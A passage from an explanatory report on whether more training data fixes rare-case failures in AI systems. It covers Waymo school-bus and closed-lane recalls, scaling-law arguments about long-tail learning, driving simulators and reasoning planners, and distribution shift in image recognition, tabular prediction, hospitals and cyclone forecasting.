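The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one of these later cases. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

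Anyone who looks carefully at such a bus can label the situation correctly, but here the system asked a person and got the wrong label. The result looked the same as the previous autumn's violations, but the cause was different, and the November fix could have worked as intended without preventing it. A model trained on many such answers would learn the wrong rule. "People can label it" therefore means that people are able to give the right answer, and a company still has to check that they do.

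NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026, announced on 9 November, to find out whether the fix was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025.

This is weaker evidence that the fix failed than it seems. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query, and by 2026 the fleet was driving twice as many miles each week. If the agency's count covers that whole year, the cars drove roughly ten times as far after the fix as in the two months before it. The rate of violations per mile could have fallen by four fifths, and most violations would still have come after the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the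 total needed to settle the matter is not public. It also reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March, though schools were on summer holiday for part of that time.

The incidents show that one quick fix was not enough, even for an easily recognised situation that occurs every school day. Waymo found the fault and updated its whole fleet within two months of the first known incident, but its cars were still passing school buses in January.

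NHTSA is also investigating a crash in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. Waymo told NHTSA that the child had minor injuries. The situation was ordinary, and Waymo gives a similar example, with a pedestrian and a parked car, when it describes hazards its cars meet regularly.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars have driven only a limited distance on freeways, and in 2026 they repeatedly entered construction zones there. The company has tried to fix this more than once. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers events up to June. Rivers (2026) reports the autumn counts from later recall documents in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

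| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction. |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software in 3,871 vehicles, and resumes freeway driving on 25 June. |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents happen in closed lanes. |
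| 9 November | Three more incidents happen. |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways. |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second freeway recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. |

Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April incidents until it had made the cars better at noticing and responding to closures. The May incidents had a partly different cause. In some cases the software did not recognise the construction zone, and in others it gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. A car that swerves away from a slow lorry into a coned-off lane may have detected the cones. To correct that, engineers have to change how the software ranks dangers, because more photographs of cones would not be enough.

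The June update addressed both causes. It made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, ranked those zones higher among freeway hazards, and slowed a car whenever it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned roadworks and made it easier for remote workers to help a car that had entered a closure.

Eleven more incidents followed between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo said that they happened in unusual circumstances and caused no collisions or injuries, Claims Journal reports. California's Department of Motor Vehicles took a more serious view, because construction workers were present in the zones cars had entered. It called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, and noted that the latest incidents came after restrictions and corrective measures that followed those of 18 May.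 The ban covers testing as well as passenger service and will last until Waymo shows that it has an effective fix. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways across the United States.

People could easily supply examples of closed lanes, but Waymo's experience suggests that having them doesn't necessarily lead to a quick fix. The company had at least thirteen failures from the spring to study, a fleet full of cameras and a strong incentive to solve the problem, yet its cars still entered closed lanes in the autumn.

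There are at least three possible reasons, and the public evidence is not enough to choose between them. The new closures may have differed from the old ones in ways that affected how the model handled them, which would support Marcus's view that the world keeps producing new oddities. There may have been enough examples, but they may have made up too small a share of training to change the car's behaviour, as happened in the maze experiments. Or the main fault may lie in how the software ranks hazards rather than in the data. Waymo did not say in its June filing how much of the remedy was retraining and how much was other software changes.

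Incident counts are also a poor measure of progress unless we know how many freeway miles the cars drove or how many closures they passed. The fleet grew between the two recalls, and the cars may have handled far more closures correctly in October than in May. That was not enough for the regulator. A car that enters one closure in ten thousand can still kill a worker, and every car in the fleet can make the same mistake because they all run similar software. The three cars of 9 November entered the same closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame.

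None of these incidents affects the crash comparison. They caused no collisions, and Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways anyway. The crash figures and the recalls are compatible because cars can become much safer on average while a rare failure persists.

### Correcting the car or keeping it away

Waymo has dealt with some failures by changing how the car drives and with others, such as flooding, by keeping the car away from the situation. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit came to a flooded stretch that it could not safely cross. The software detected the water and slowed the car but did not stop it. That day, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, describes these restrictions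 as an interim remedy. Waymo was still developing a final one when it filed the report in May.

In the average introduced earlier, better driving lowers e(x), the error rate in a given situation, while withdrawing cars from that situation cuts q(x), the share of driving that involves it, to zero or nearly zero. Both reduce failures, and withdrawal does so much faster. But withdrawal doesn't make the car any better at handling floods, so the failures can return when Waymo lifts the restriction or a road floods without warning.

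Withdrawal also works only when someone can predict where the situation will arise. Waymo can get a list of planned roadworks and a forecast of heavy rain, and it can avoid freeways entirely. But a school bus may stop on almost any street. School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while students were travelling to and from school, which would avoid most school buses but suspend service for several hours a day.

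| Failure | Change to how the car drives | Withdrawal from the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | Completed 17 November 2025, but incidents continued | Requested by two school districts |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | Completed 29 June 2026, but incidents continued; another remedy is in development | No freeway driving since November 2026 |
| Driving into floods on faster roads | In development in May 2026 | Restrictions since 20 April 2026 |
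| Misreading police hand signals | Completed 6 November 2026 | |

This distinction matters when a company reports that it has solved a problem. If flood incidents stop while the cars stay away from floods, passengers benefit, but the drop is not evidence that the model has learned to handle floods. A low crash rate on a restricted set of roads is likewise weak evidence of how safe the cars would be elsewhere. Withdrawal can also slow learning, since cars that stay off freeways record no new lane closures there. Waymo would then have to rely on older recordings, staged closures and simulation.

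The hand-signal recall, which Waymo also filed on 19 November, is the clearest recent case of a correction without withdrawal. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions at an intersection, and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. A human driver would probably have waited to see the officer again, because an instruction to stop still applies when the officer is out of sight.

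Waymo finished that update on 6 November. About four days later, one of its cars came upon California police holding back traffic on a freeway and drove onto the shoulder to get past them before they blocked its way. The update was for manual directions at intersections, which look little like a line of police vehicles on a freeway, but a human driver would recognize both as police telling traffic to wait.

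## How much data would the rarest driving cases need?

Companies need very different amounts of driving data to teach a car and to prove that it is safe. A few thousand well-chosen recordings can make a car noticeably better at one rare manoeuvre. Proving that a car kills fewer people than human drivers takes hundreds of millions of miles, however good the car is.

### Miles to prove safety

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out the distance for RAND, an American research institute. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles of driving. If a self-driving car had exactly this death rate, its chance of getting through one mile without a death would be R = 1 − 0.0000000109, and its chance of getting through n miles would be Rⁿ. Once that chance falls to 5%, a record of n miles without a death is good evidence that the car's true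 rate is lower. Setting Rⁿ to 0.05 gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover this distance. A single death along the way would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is below a limit, requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Safer cars would have to drive even farther to reach that many deaths.

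Injuries are far more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would be enough. Waymo's injury figures are therefore much more certain than any it could publish on deaths. Its cars have covered 271 million driverless miles, close to the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths. But their calculation assumes no deaths and a constant death rate, and Waymo's cars have changed over those miles.

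The formula also leaves out what engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, one researcher describes reworking the problem to include people's confidence in the car before it is driven there. Strong claims were still hard to prove, and the result depended heavily on that initial confidence.

These miles need not teach the car anything, since it may spend nearly all of them in situations it already handles.

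### Why a rare case is slow to learn

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, of the self-driving technology company Mobileye, argued in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (May 2026) that collecting more ordinary driving data is an extremely slow way to teach a model rare cases. Their argument is about stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, which adjusts the model slightly after each example or small batch to bring its output closer to the recorded answer.

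They analyse a small network trained on recordings, 90% of which show the same common situation. This situation has two equally good answers, much as a driver may pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and each recording shows one of them at random. The other 10% show many different rare cases, each with a single correct answer.

1. A rare case with probability p turns up about pT times in T training steps. Its answer never changes, so each appearance shifts the relevant value in the same direction. The total shift, the signal, is about pT.
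2. The common situation keeps shifting the model too, even after the model has correctly learned that left and right are equally good. A recording of a car passing on the left shifts it towards left, and the next may shift it back. These shifts average zero but rarely cancel exactly, just as T coin tosses usually leave a gap of about √T between heads and tails. Only about 1/√d of each shift affects the value that matters for the rare case, where d is the dimension of the problem (here, how many numbers describe each input). The noise is therefore about √(T/d).
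3. Dividing signal by noise gives p√(Td). The model learns the case reliably only when this ratio reaches about 1, so T must be at least about 1/(d·p²).

With d = 1,000, the formula gives these figures:

| How often the case appears in training | Steps needed | Appearances in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 billion | 10,000 |

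A case that is ten times rarer takes a hundred times as many training steps to learn. It appears a tenth as often, and the model needs to see it ten times as many times because more noise builds up between appearances.

### From one rare case to the whole tail

To find out how quickly the overall error falls, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the rare cases follow a Zipf distribution. The i-th most common case then has a probability proportional to 1/iˢ, where s is a constant above 1. The closer s is to 1, the more of the total probability lies in very rare cases.

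Suppose the model has learned the i most common cases and fails on all the others. Its error, ε, is the combined probability of those others. Leaving out constant factors:

- ε ≈ i^(1−s), which is what the probabilities beyond rank i add up to
- therefore i ≈ ε^(−1/(s−1))
- the case at rank i has probability p ≈ i^(−s) ≈ ε^(s/(s−1))
- putting this p into T ≈ 1/(d·p²) gives T ≈ 1/(d·ε^(2s/(s−1)))

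The error therefore falls as T^(−(s−1)/(2s)). If s is 2, the exponent is −1/4 and halving the error takes 16 times as much training. If s is 1.25, the exponent is −0.1 and halving the error takes 1,024 times as much.

Much of this slowness comes from the tail alone. If a model could learn every case from one appearance, T would be about 1/p and the exponent would be (s−1)/s. For s = 1.25 that is 0.2, so halving the error would take 32 times as much training. Noise from ambiguous cases halves the exponent to 0.1. The two researchers chose s = 1.25 as an example and did not measure it in driving records, so they have not shown that the exponent for driving is 0.1.

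### Does the argument hold for real systems?

The network in the argument has a single hidden layer, far fewer than the models that drive cars. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture, but do not prove, that deeper networks learn rare cases even more slowly. However, two of the argument's assumptions may make rare cases seem harder to learn than they are. Like Zhao's proof, it assumes that the correct answers to different cases are unrelated, whereas a model that has learned to brake for a dog has probably learned something about braking for deer. It also assumes that noise builds up without limit. In real training, once random shifts have biased the model towards left over right, the common examples will on average push it back, so the noise may level off.

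The most important assumption is that training draws examples at their natural frequency, because engineers can change how often a case appears. If they raise a one-in-a-million case to one in a thousand, the steps needed fall from a billion to about 1,000. Those 1,000 steps contain the case only about once, which is enough in the argument because each rare case is always the same input. But real deer differ in size, speed and lighting, so engineers would need to find or make many examples.

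Engineers could also reduce the noise by changing the labels. If the label for the common situation recorded that left and right were both correct, a model that already rated them equally would need no correction.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua support their argument with evidence from language models. They attribute a data exponent below 0.1 to "the Chinchilla law" and calculate that cutting error a hundredfold would take 10²⁰ times as much data. But *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Google DeepMind's Chinchilla language model, reports a data exponent of 0.28. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed most of the data, corrected a fault in the fitting, and got about 0.37.

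The lower figure matches the earlier *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which found exponents of 0.095 for data and 0.076 for model size. Its formula has no separate floor. A curve flattens as it approaches a floor, so fitting it without one makes the exponent look smaller.

If a is the exponent, a hundredfold cut takes 100^(1/a) times as much data:

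| Source of the exponent | Exponent for data | Data needed for a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.095 | about 10²¹ times as much |
| Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's example | 0.1 | 10²⁰ times as much |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.28 | about 14 million times as much |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.37 | about 290,000 times as much |

For the two Chinchilla fits, the cut applies only to the part of the loss that more data can remove. All of these figures measure how well a model predicts text, not how often a car fails.

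Even the corrected estimates for driving are enormous. Waymo's scaling study used 5.6 million miles. If driving followed the exponent of 0.37, cutting error a hundredfold would take about 1.6 trillion miles, roughly half of what all Americans drive in a year. At 0.28, it would take about 26 years of all American driving. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua overstated the data needed by a factor of at least seven trillion, but they are still right that a company can't expect to reach very low error rates just by recording more ordinary driving.

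Rare cases may not be the reason language models improve slowly, either. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict data exponents from two properties of text: how quickly the statistical link between two words weakens as they get farther apart, and how much easier it becomes to predict the next word as the preceding passage gets longer. Their formula has no adjustable constants, and its predictions closely matched the exponents they measured on two collections of text. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's explanation may still apply to driving, but slow progress in language models is weak evidence for it.

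They also have a commercial interest in the conclusion. On the same day they published a second essay, *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), which presents a Mobileye tool for finding rare cases as the better approach. That interest is a reason to look for evidence from other companies, but it doesn't make the argument wrong, and anyone can check the algebra.

### What driving data shows

In Waymo's study of motion forecasting and planning, Baniodeh and colleagues cut 5.6 million miles of driving into 59.8 million segments and trained 84 models of different sizes. As the amount of computation C increased, the best model size grew as C^0.63 and the best number of training examples as C^0.44. With ten times the computation, the best model would therefore be about 4.3 times as large and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples.

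These exponents describe how to divide computation, not how quickly error falls with more data. In the formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, they determine only the ratio of β to α, which is about 1.4, so they neither support nor contradict an exponent of 0.1.

Another result fits Mobileye's argument better. The best driving models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computation, and they learned from correspondingly more data. The Waymo team suspects this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a lot of driving data to learn the less common manoeuvres.

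The team also let the models drive a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time. They counted a run as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell as training computation grew, so scale improved the driving as well as the predictions. The team chose interesting and varied scenes but reported only one total for all of them, which doesn't show whether the models improved on the rarest kinds.

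In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of data more directly. Working with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, they trained models on between 10,000 and four million recorded demonstrations and compared each planned path with the one the human driver took. The average distance between the two paths fell in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power −0.188, or by about 12% with each doubling. At that rate, reducing the distance a hundredfold would take more than 40 billion times as much data.

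In simulated driving, however, Zheng and colleagues found no such law. Scores for safety and comfort rose quickly at first, then began to rise more slowly at some point between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. The simulator covered only 100 scenes, so this is weaker evidence than the path measurements.

They then changed the mix of data while keeping the total amount constant. They chose two kinds of situation that the model handled badly, one of which was joining a main road from a side road. Doubling the number of these examples cut the error on them by 9.7% to 16.9%, and quadrupling it cut the error by 22.8% to 32.9%. By their formula, doubling the entire data set would cut the average error by about 12%, and quadrupling it would cut the error by about 23%. A few hundred or a few thousand targeted recordings therefore reduced the error in these situations about as much as millions of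 untargeted ones would be expected to reduce the average error.

*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) also supports targeted collection. In its experiments, the benefit of extra data differed greatly between keeping a lane, changing lanes and turning.

### Finding rare cases and naming them

Most companies start by searching recordings they already have. *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* (Kannan, 2026) reports that Motional, an American self-driving company, picked 105 hours of rare situations out of 10,000 hours of human driving. According to *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the recordings were cut into 30-second clips, and a model trained on images and language rated the difficulty of each from 1 to 10. Human experts then checked every clip that scored 5 or more. A clip qualified only if it showed something unusual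 that made the driver do something different, such as brake or change lanes.

The experts confirmed 81.72% of the clips they saw. That figure measures how often the model was right when it picked a clip, but not how many difficult clips it missed. If the model fails to detect a danger, it may give the clip a low score, and then no person will look at it.

Mobileye's tool, Meteor, starts from the driving model's mistakes instead. If the model misses a pedestrian, Meteor proposes an explanation in words, such as that the model recognises people only when their head, torso and legs are visible. It then searches millions of hours of recordings for similar cases, using phrases such as "torso visible, no legs". If the driving model does much worse than usual on these cases, Meteor accepts the explanation and sends them to training. When there are too few real examples, a generative model makes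 synthetic ones.

As in the maze experiments, this is a two-player game. Meteor searches for the kind of situation with the highest average error, and training then reduces that error. Meteor uses the average because a single very bad result may come from a wrong label, and training on that example repeatedly would do harm. A problem that persists across many variations of a scene is more likely to be real.

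Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conclude that the long tail is "enumerable" with the right tools. Kannan, who leads autonomy technology at Motional, thinks it is impossible to imagine and prepare for every rare case. Meteor's design partly supports Kannan's view. It starts with failures on examples Mobileye already has, and it counts a failure as reproducible only if it can name the situation. It can therefore turn one recorded aircraft on a road into hundreds of variations, but something must first lead it to aircraft. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give no figures for how much Meteor improves a car's driving.

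### Can a simulator produce what nobody has thought of?

Generative simulators can show situations that a company's cars have never recorded. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes one based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a very large and varied collection of videos and generates scenes a user can move through. Waymo trained the model further to produce what its cars' cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) would record. Engineers can describe a scene in words, move other road users, or change how the Waymo car drives. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded street with furniture floating in it.

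An engineer can ask the simulator for an elephant only after thinking of elephants, but the simulator still helps by supplying examples the engineer lacks. It may also add details that nobody asked for, and some of these may be new to Waymo, because Genie 3 learned from far more than Waymo's recordings.

A program could also search the simulator for scenes in which the car fails. It might find that the car handles floods and elephants but not an elephant standing in a flood, even if nobody had listed that combination. But the program can only find scenes that the simulator can generate, and it needs a way to recognise failure. It can easily detect a collision. If the car drives past a police officer who has told it to wait, the program will count this as a failure only if somebody has already included that rule in the scoring.

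Realism is harder to check for the strangest scenes. Waymo can compare a simulated lane closure with thousands of real ones, but it has few or no lidar recordings of tornadoes. Waymo says its most realistic simulations are made from real video, such as dashcam footage, so someone must already have filmed those scenes.

Simulated miles cannot simply replace the 275 million real ones. How often dangerous situations occur in a simulator depends on the people and models that built it, so a low death rate there is little evidence about real roads unless the company can show that those situations occur as often in the simulator as on real roads.

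### Models that reason about unfamiliar scenes

In situations that nobody has recorded or simulated, the car has to work out what to do from what it already knows. Many newer driving models try to do this by writing out their reasoning before they choose a path. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested several of these models on a collection of unusual scenes, including accidents, road closures and bad weather. None of the models had trained on the collection.

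The best reasoning model, Alpamayo 2, scored 5.06, while two earlier models that plan without written reasoning, UniAD and DMAD, scored 3.29 and 3.52. Another reasoning model, AutoVLA, scored only 3.13. Scores between 3 and 5 correspond to plans that ignore an instruction or use the wrong speed, so even the best average was barely above that range. The models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of Alpamayo 2's higher score came from reasoning.

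Results are similar on another test, Fail2Drive, which puts models in simulated situations they have not trained on, such as completely blocked roads and animals crossing. *BLUE* (2026) reports that changing how a driving model uses language raised its success rate on this test from 55% to 59%, so it still failed about two times in five.

Written explanations can also help during training. A recording of a car slowing down doesn't show whether the driver was reacting to the cones, the worker or the car ahead. Huang and colleagues added labels that explain each decision and rate the alternatives as safe, suboptimal or unsafe. Models trained with these labels planned better even when the researchers turned off the models' written reasoning. In *AnchorReasoning*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added explanations to 416,119 frames from Waymo's collection of difficult scenes, which improved the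 paths planned by eight models. In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's terms, explanations give each rare example a stronger signal, so engineers may need fewer examples.

At present, however, the models' planned paths often don't match the actions they state in writing. Wagner and colleagues found mismatches in 50% to 97% of scenes, depending on the model. Alpamayo 2's plans fully followed its reasoning in only 14% of scenes. When the researchers corrupted the reasoning into nonsense, the plans changed little.

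When a model's written action and its planned path disagreed, the written action was usually better. In one typical failure, a model wrote that the right side of its lane was closed and that it would slow down and steer left, then planned to go straight at the same speed. When the researchers instead used a simple model of a car's motion to turn the written actions into plans, the plans usually improved without any new training data.

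## Has more data cured failures in image recognition, medicine and weather forecasting?

Researchers in image recognition and weather forecasting can remove one kind of example from a model's training data, retrain the model and see what it can no longer do. This measures the value of that kind of data much more directly than crash records do.

### New test images for an old task

For about a decade, researchers measured progress in image recognition on ImageNet, a data set with about 1.2 million training photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 kinds of object, such as a minibus or a golden retriever. In 2019, Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar collected new test images to find out whether the progress was real. In the lecture *Generalization bounds, scaling, multimodal models*, Schmidt (2023) describes how they copied the original procedure as closely as they could. They searched the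 photo site Flickr for each kind of object, then paid online workers to pick out the images that showed it. Every model did substantially worse on the new images. Accuracy typically fell by 11 percentage points, equal to about five years of progress.

The ranking of the models hardly changed between the old test images and the new ones. If researchers had tuned their models to the old images through long use, the models that did best on those images should have lost their lead on the new ones. Schmidt attributes almost all of the drop to distribution shift.

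People would struggle to see this shift. For each image, the team recorded what share of the workers who saw it picked it as showing the object. They then built three test sets that differed in how easy the images were to recognise by this measure.

| Average share of workers who picked the image | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|
| 73% | −12 points |
| 85% | −3 points |
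| 93% | +2 points |

Every image in these sets has a correct label, yet accuracy differs by 14 points between the hardest set and the easiest. The original test images average 71%, so the hardest set matches them most closely, but it still shows the largest drop in accuracy. How easily people recognise an image therefore greatly affects accuracy, but it can't be the only difference between the old and new images.

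### Measuring robustness fairly

The size of a drop in score is a poor measure of how well a model performs on shifted data. In Schmidt's example, model A scores 80% on familiar images and 75% on shifted ones, while model B scores 90% and 77%. B loses 13 points and A only 5, but B is better on both kinds of image.

Researchers correct for this by plotting many ordinary models, with accuracy on familiar images along one axis and accuracy on shifted images along the other. The points lie close to a line, which gives the shifted accuracy to expect from any familiar accuracy. Then:

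effective robustness = actual accuracy under Q − accuracy under Q that the line predicts from accuracy under P

If the line predicts 69% for A and 79% for B, A's effective robustness is +6 points and B's is −2. A model that moves up along the line has become better at the task in general, but only a model above the line has lost less accuracy to the shift than its general ability would predict.

By 2020, Schmidt and others had compared more than 200 models on more than 200 shifts in the test data. On the new ImageNet test, techniques designed to make models robust did not raise accuracy above the level expected from the models' scores on the original test. Only training on far more data did, in one case a billion images from Instagram, and the gain was small.

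### CLIP and the missing drawings

A much larger gain came in 2021 with CLIP, a model from OpenAI that learned from 400 million web images and their captions instead of ImageNet's labeled images. CLIP lost much less accuracy than earlier models on sketches, paintings and unusual photographs. In 2022, Fang and colleagues traced the gain to the diversity of its training images and found that the captions contributed little.

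Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested whether CLIP did well only because its training data contained images very similar to the test images. They removed such images from a large web collection until the rest were no more similar to the test images than ImageNet's training photographs are. A CLIP model trained on the remaining images did worse on some tests, but its accuracy stayed high overall.

Their later study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), removed a whole style of image instead. The researchers separated natural photographs from renditions, such as drawings and paintings. They trained one CLIP model on photographs alone and another on an equally large random sample of web images, roughly 8% to 14% of them renditions. The model trained on photographs did significantly worse on renditions at every scale they tried. When they replaced 13 or 16 million photographs with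 renditions, accuracy changed greatly on renditions but hardly at all on photographs.

After the first removal, the data still contained drawings of many things, so a model could learn from them what drawings look like, learn from photographs what a violin looks like, and then recognise a drawn violin. After the second, it had no drawings to learn from. CLIP can apparently combine familiar elements in new ways, but it performs much worse on a style entirely missing from its training data. That supports Marcus's view that performance depends on resemblance to the training data. It also means people can cure this failure, since anyone can label a drawing of a violin.

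### When more of the same data does harm

CLIP's training data was varied as well as large. Adding more examples from the same source can have a different effect. Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) found this in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, a study of tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet. For eight prediction tasks, such as spotting bank fraud and forecasting flight delays, they increased the number of training examples from 10,000 to as many as ten million. At each size, they tested the models on familiar data, which came from the training period but was not used for training, and on shifted data, which in most tasks came from a later period. For flight delays, the training data covered 2016 to 2022 and the shifted test covered 2024.

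With up to about a million examples, accuracy on familiar and shifted data mostly improved together. Beyond that, performance on shifted data depended on the validation set, the examples that engineers use to choose a model's settings and decide when to stop training. When the validation set came from the training period, neural networks kept improving on familiar data but got worse on shifted data in several tasks, most clearly in predicting weather, flight delays and cooking times. When the validation set came from the later period, performance on shifted data generally improved or held steady. LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, had the same problem, but less severely.

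To find out why, Rubachev and colleagues trained 95,700 neural networks of different sizes. On familiar data, larger networks did better, and their advantage grew with the amount of training data. On shifted data, networks with about 100,000 adjustable values usually did as well as those of any other size. An engineer who checks only familiar data will therefore tend to choose a larger network than the new period requires. Larger networks probably use their extra capacity to learn patterns that hold only in the training period.

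The harm resembles the hydrogen failure described earlier, in which adding materials without hydrogen made predictions for hydrogen compounds worse, but here the remedy took few new examples. The researchers also trained networks only on flights from March to December 2020, during the pandemic, and still tested them on 2024. They used flights from 2023 only to choose settings and decide when to stop training. With as few as 5,000 of these, the networks stayed fairly stable as the number of pandemic flights grew, and using 40,000 made little difference.

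They also tried TabPFN 3.5, a model that has already been trained on other tables and takes the examples for a new task as input when it makes a prediction. Adding flights from 2023 to the old ones improved its predictions, but the predictions still got worse as the number of old flights grew. A small set of recent examples can therefore be more useful for checking a model than for adding to a large, outdated training set. Such examples are easy to get for flights, since an airline knows the same day whether a flight left late.

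### From one hospital to the next

Many medical predictions can also be checked eventually, because the patient either develops the condition or does not. In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis-warning model from Epic, an American health-records company, on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model missed about two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Epic revised the model the following year and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records, which treats the failure as a lack of data from each hospital.

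Models can also learn the wrong thing from a hospital's data. Lukas (2026), in *Epistemic Compression*, discusses the hundreds of AI tools that researchers developed to diagnose COVID-19. Reviewers judged the vast majority to be at high risk of bias, and some tools had learned to rely on hospital tags or the word "portable" printed on an X-ray. Such shortcuts work where the sickest patients get portable X-rays at the bedside, but fail in hospitals with different practices.

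Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained models to detect cancer in microscope slides of tissue from three hospitals, then tested them on slides from a fourth. Each hospital prepares and stains its slides in its own way, and a model can mistake these differences for signs of disease. A model trained in the standard way was right 95.2% of the time on new slides from the three training hospitals but only 78.3% of the time on slides from the fourth.

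A pathologist could fill the gap by labelling slides from the fourth hospital, but Li and colleagues more than halved the errors there without any labelled slides from it. A standard classifier learns the probability of each label given the image, so it can use any feature that separates the labels. Once a shortcut gives the right answer on most training examples, little training error remains to push the model towards the real signs of disease.

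Their generative classifier learns the reverse, the probability of the image given the label. In effect, one part of it learns what slides with cancer look like and another what slides without cancer look like. To classify a new slide, the researchers combine the two using Bayes' rule:

p(label | image) ∝ p(image | label) · p(label)

The model then picks the label with the higher result. Because it has to account for the whole image, it keeps learning after it has found a useful stain. It scored 98.3% on images from familiar hospitals and 90.8% on images from the new one.

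The same method did even better on photographs of birds, in which the background usually matches the type of bird. It raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of images from 32.2% to 79.4%. All the models trained on the same data, so changing the inductive bias achieved a gain that might otherwise have required new labels. On a task with online comments, however, the method improved the worst group's accuracy but cut accuracy on familiar data from 90.6% to 79.8%. The results on tissue slides were also noisy, and they come from a single new hospital.

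Hospitals also change over time, so old records lose value. Lukas trained models to predict which intensive-care patients would die, using 68,546 stays at one American hospital between 2008 and 2019. Each model's score is the chance that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing would score 0.5. A neural network's score fell from 0.954 on its training period to 0.760 on later patients, while the score of a simple formula based on measurements chosen by experts went from 0.733 to 0.739.

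Lukas concludes that simple models are safer where conditions change, but the network was still slightly more accurate on the later patients. His term "training AUROC" suggests that he measured the 0.954 on patients the network had trained on. If so, some of the fall came from the network memorising those patients rather than from changes at the hospital.

His point about the supply of data is more useful. He estimates, very roughly, that intensive-care records lose much of their value in about three years, because guidelines, record systems and diagnosis codes change. Although people can label every case, a hospital with 7,000 usable stays a year would then never have more than about 21,000 up-to-date examples, however long it kept collecting.

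### The missing cyclones

Nobody has to label weather data, because the correct answer to a forecast is the weather that follows. Most AI weather models learn from the years since 1979 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather. But this record is short, and people can't create hurricanes to add to it. Meteorologists use the term "gray swan" for an event that is physically possible but stronger than anything on record.

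Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, created gray swans by removing strong storms from the training data. They used FourCastNet, a model that predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses that prediction to forecast the next six hours. They trained it on five versions of the data, five times each, and then had it forecast 20 of the strongest storms from 2018 to 2023. These were roughly Category 5, the top of the scale. Stronger storms have lower air pressure at their centres, and in all 20 it fell below 970 hectopascals (hPa).

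| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, all strong storms kept | About the same |
| No storms of Category 3 or above in the tropics | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| No such storms in the western Pacific | Many Pacific storms fall well below 970 hPa |
| No such storms in the North Atlantic | Many Atlantic storms fall well below 970 hPa |

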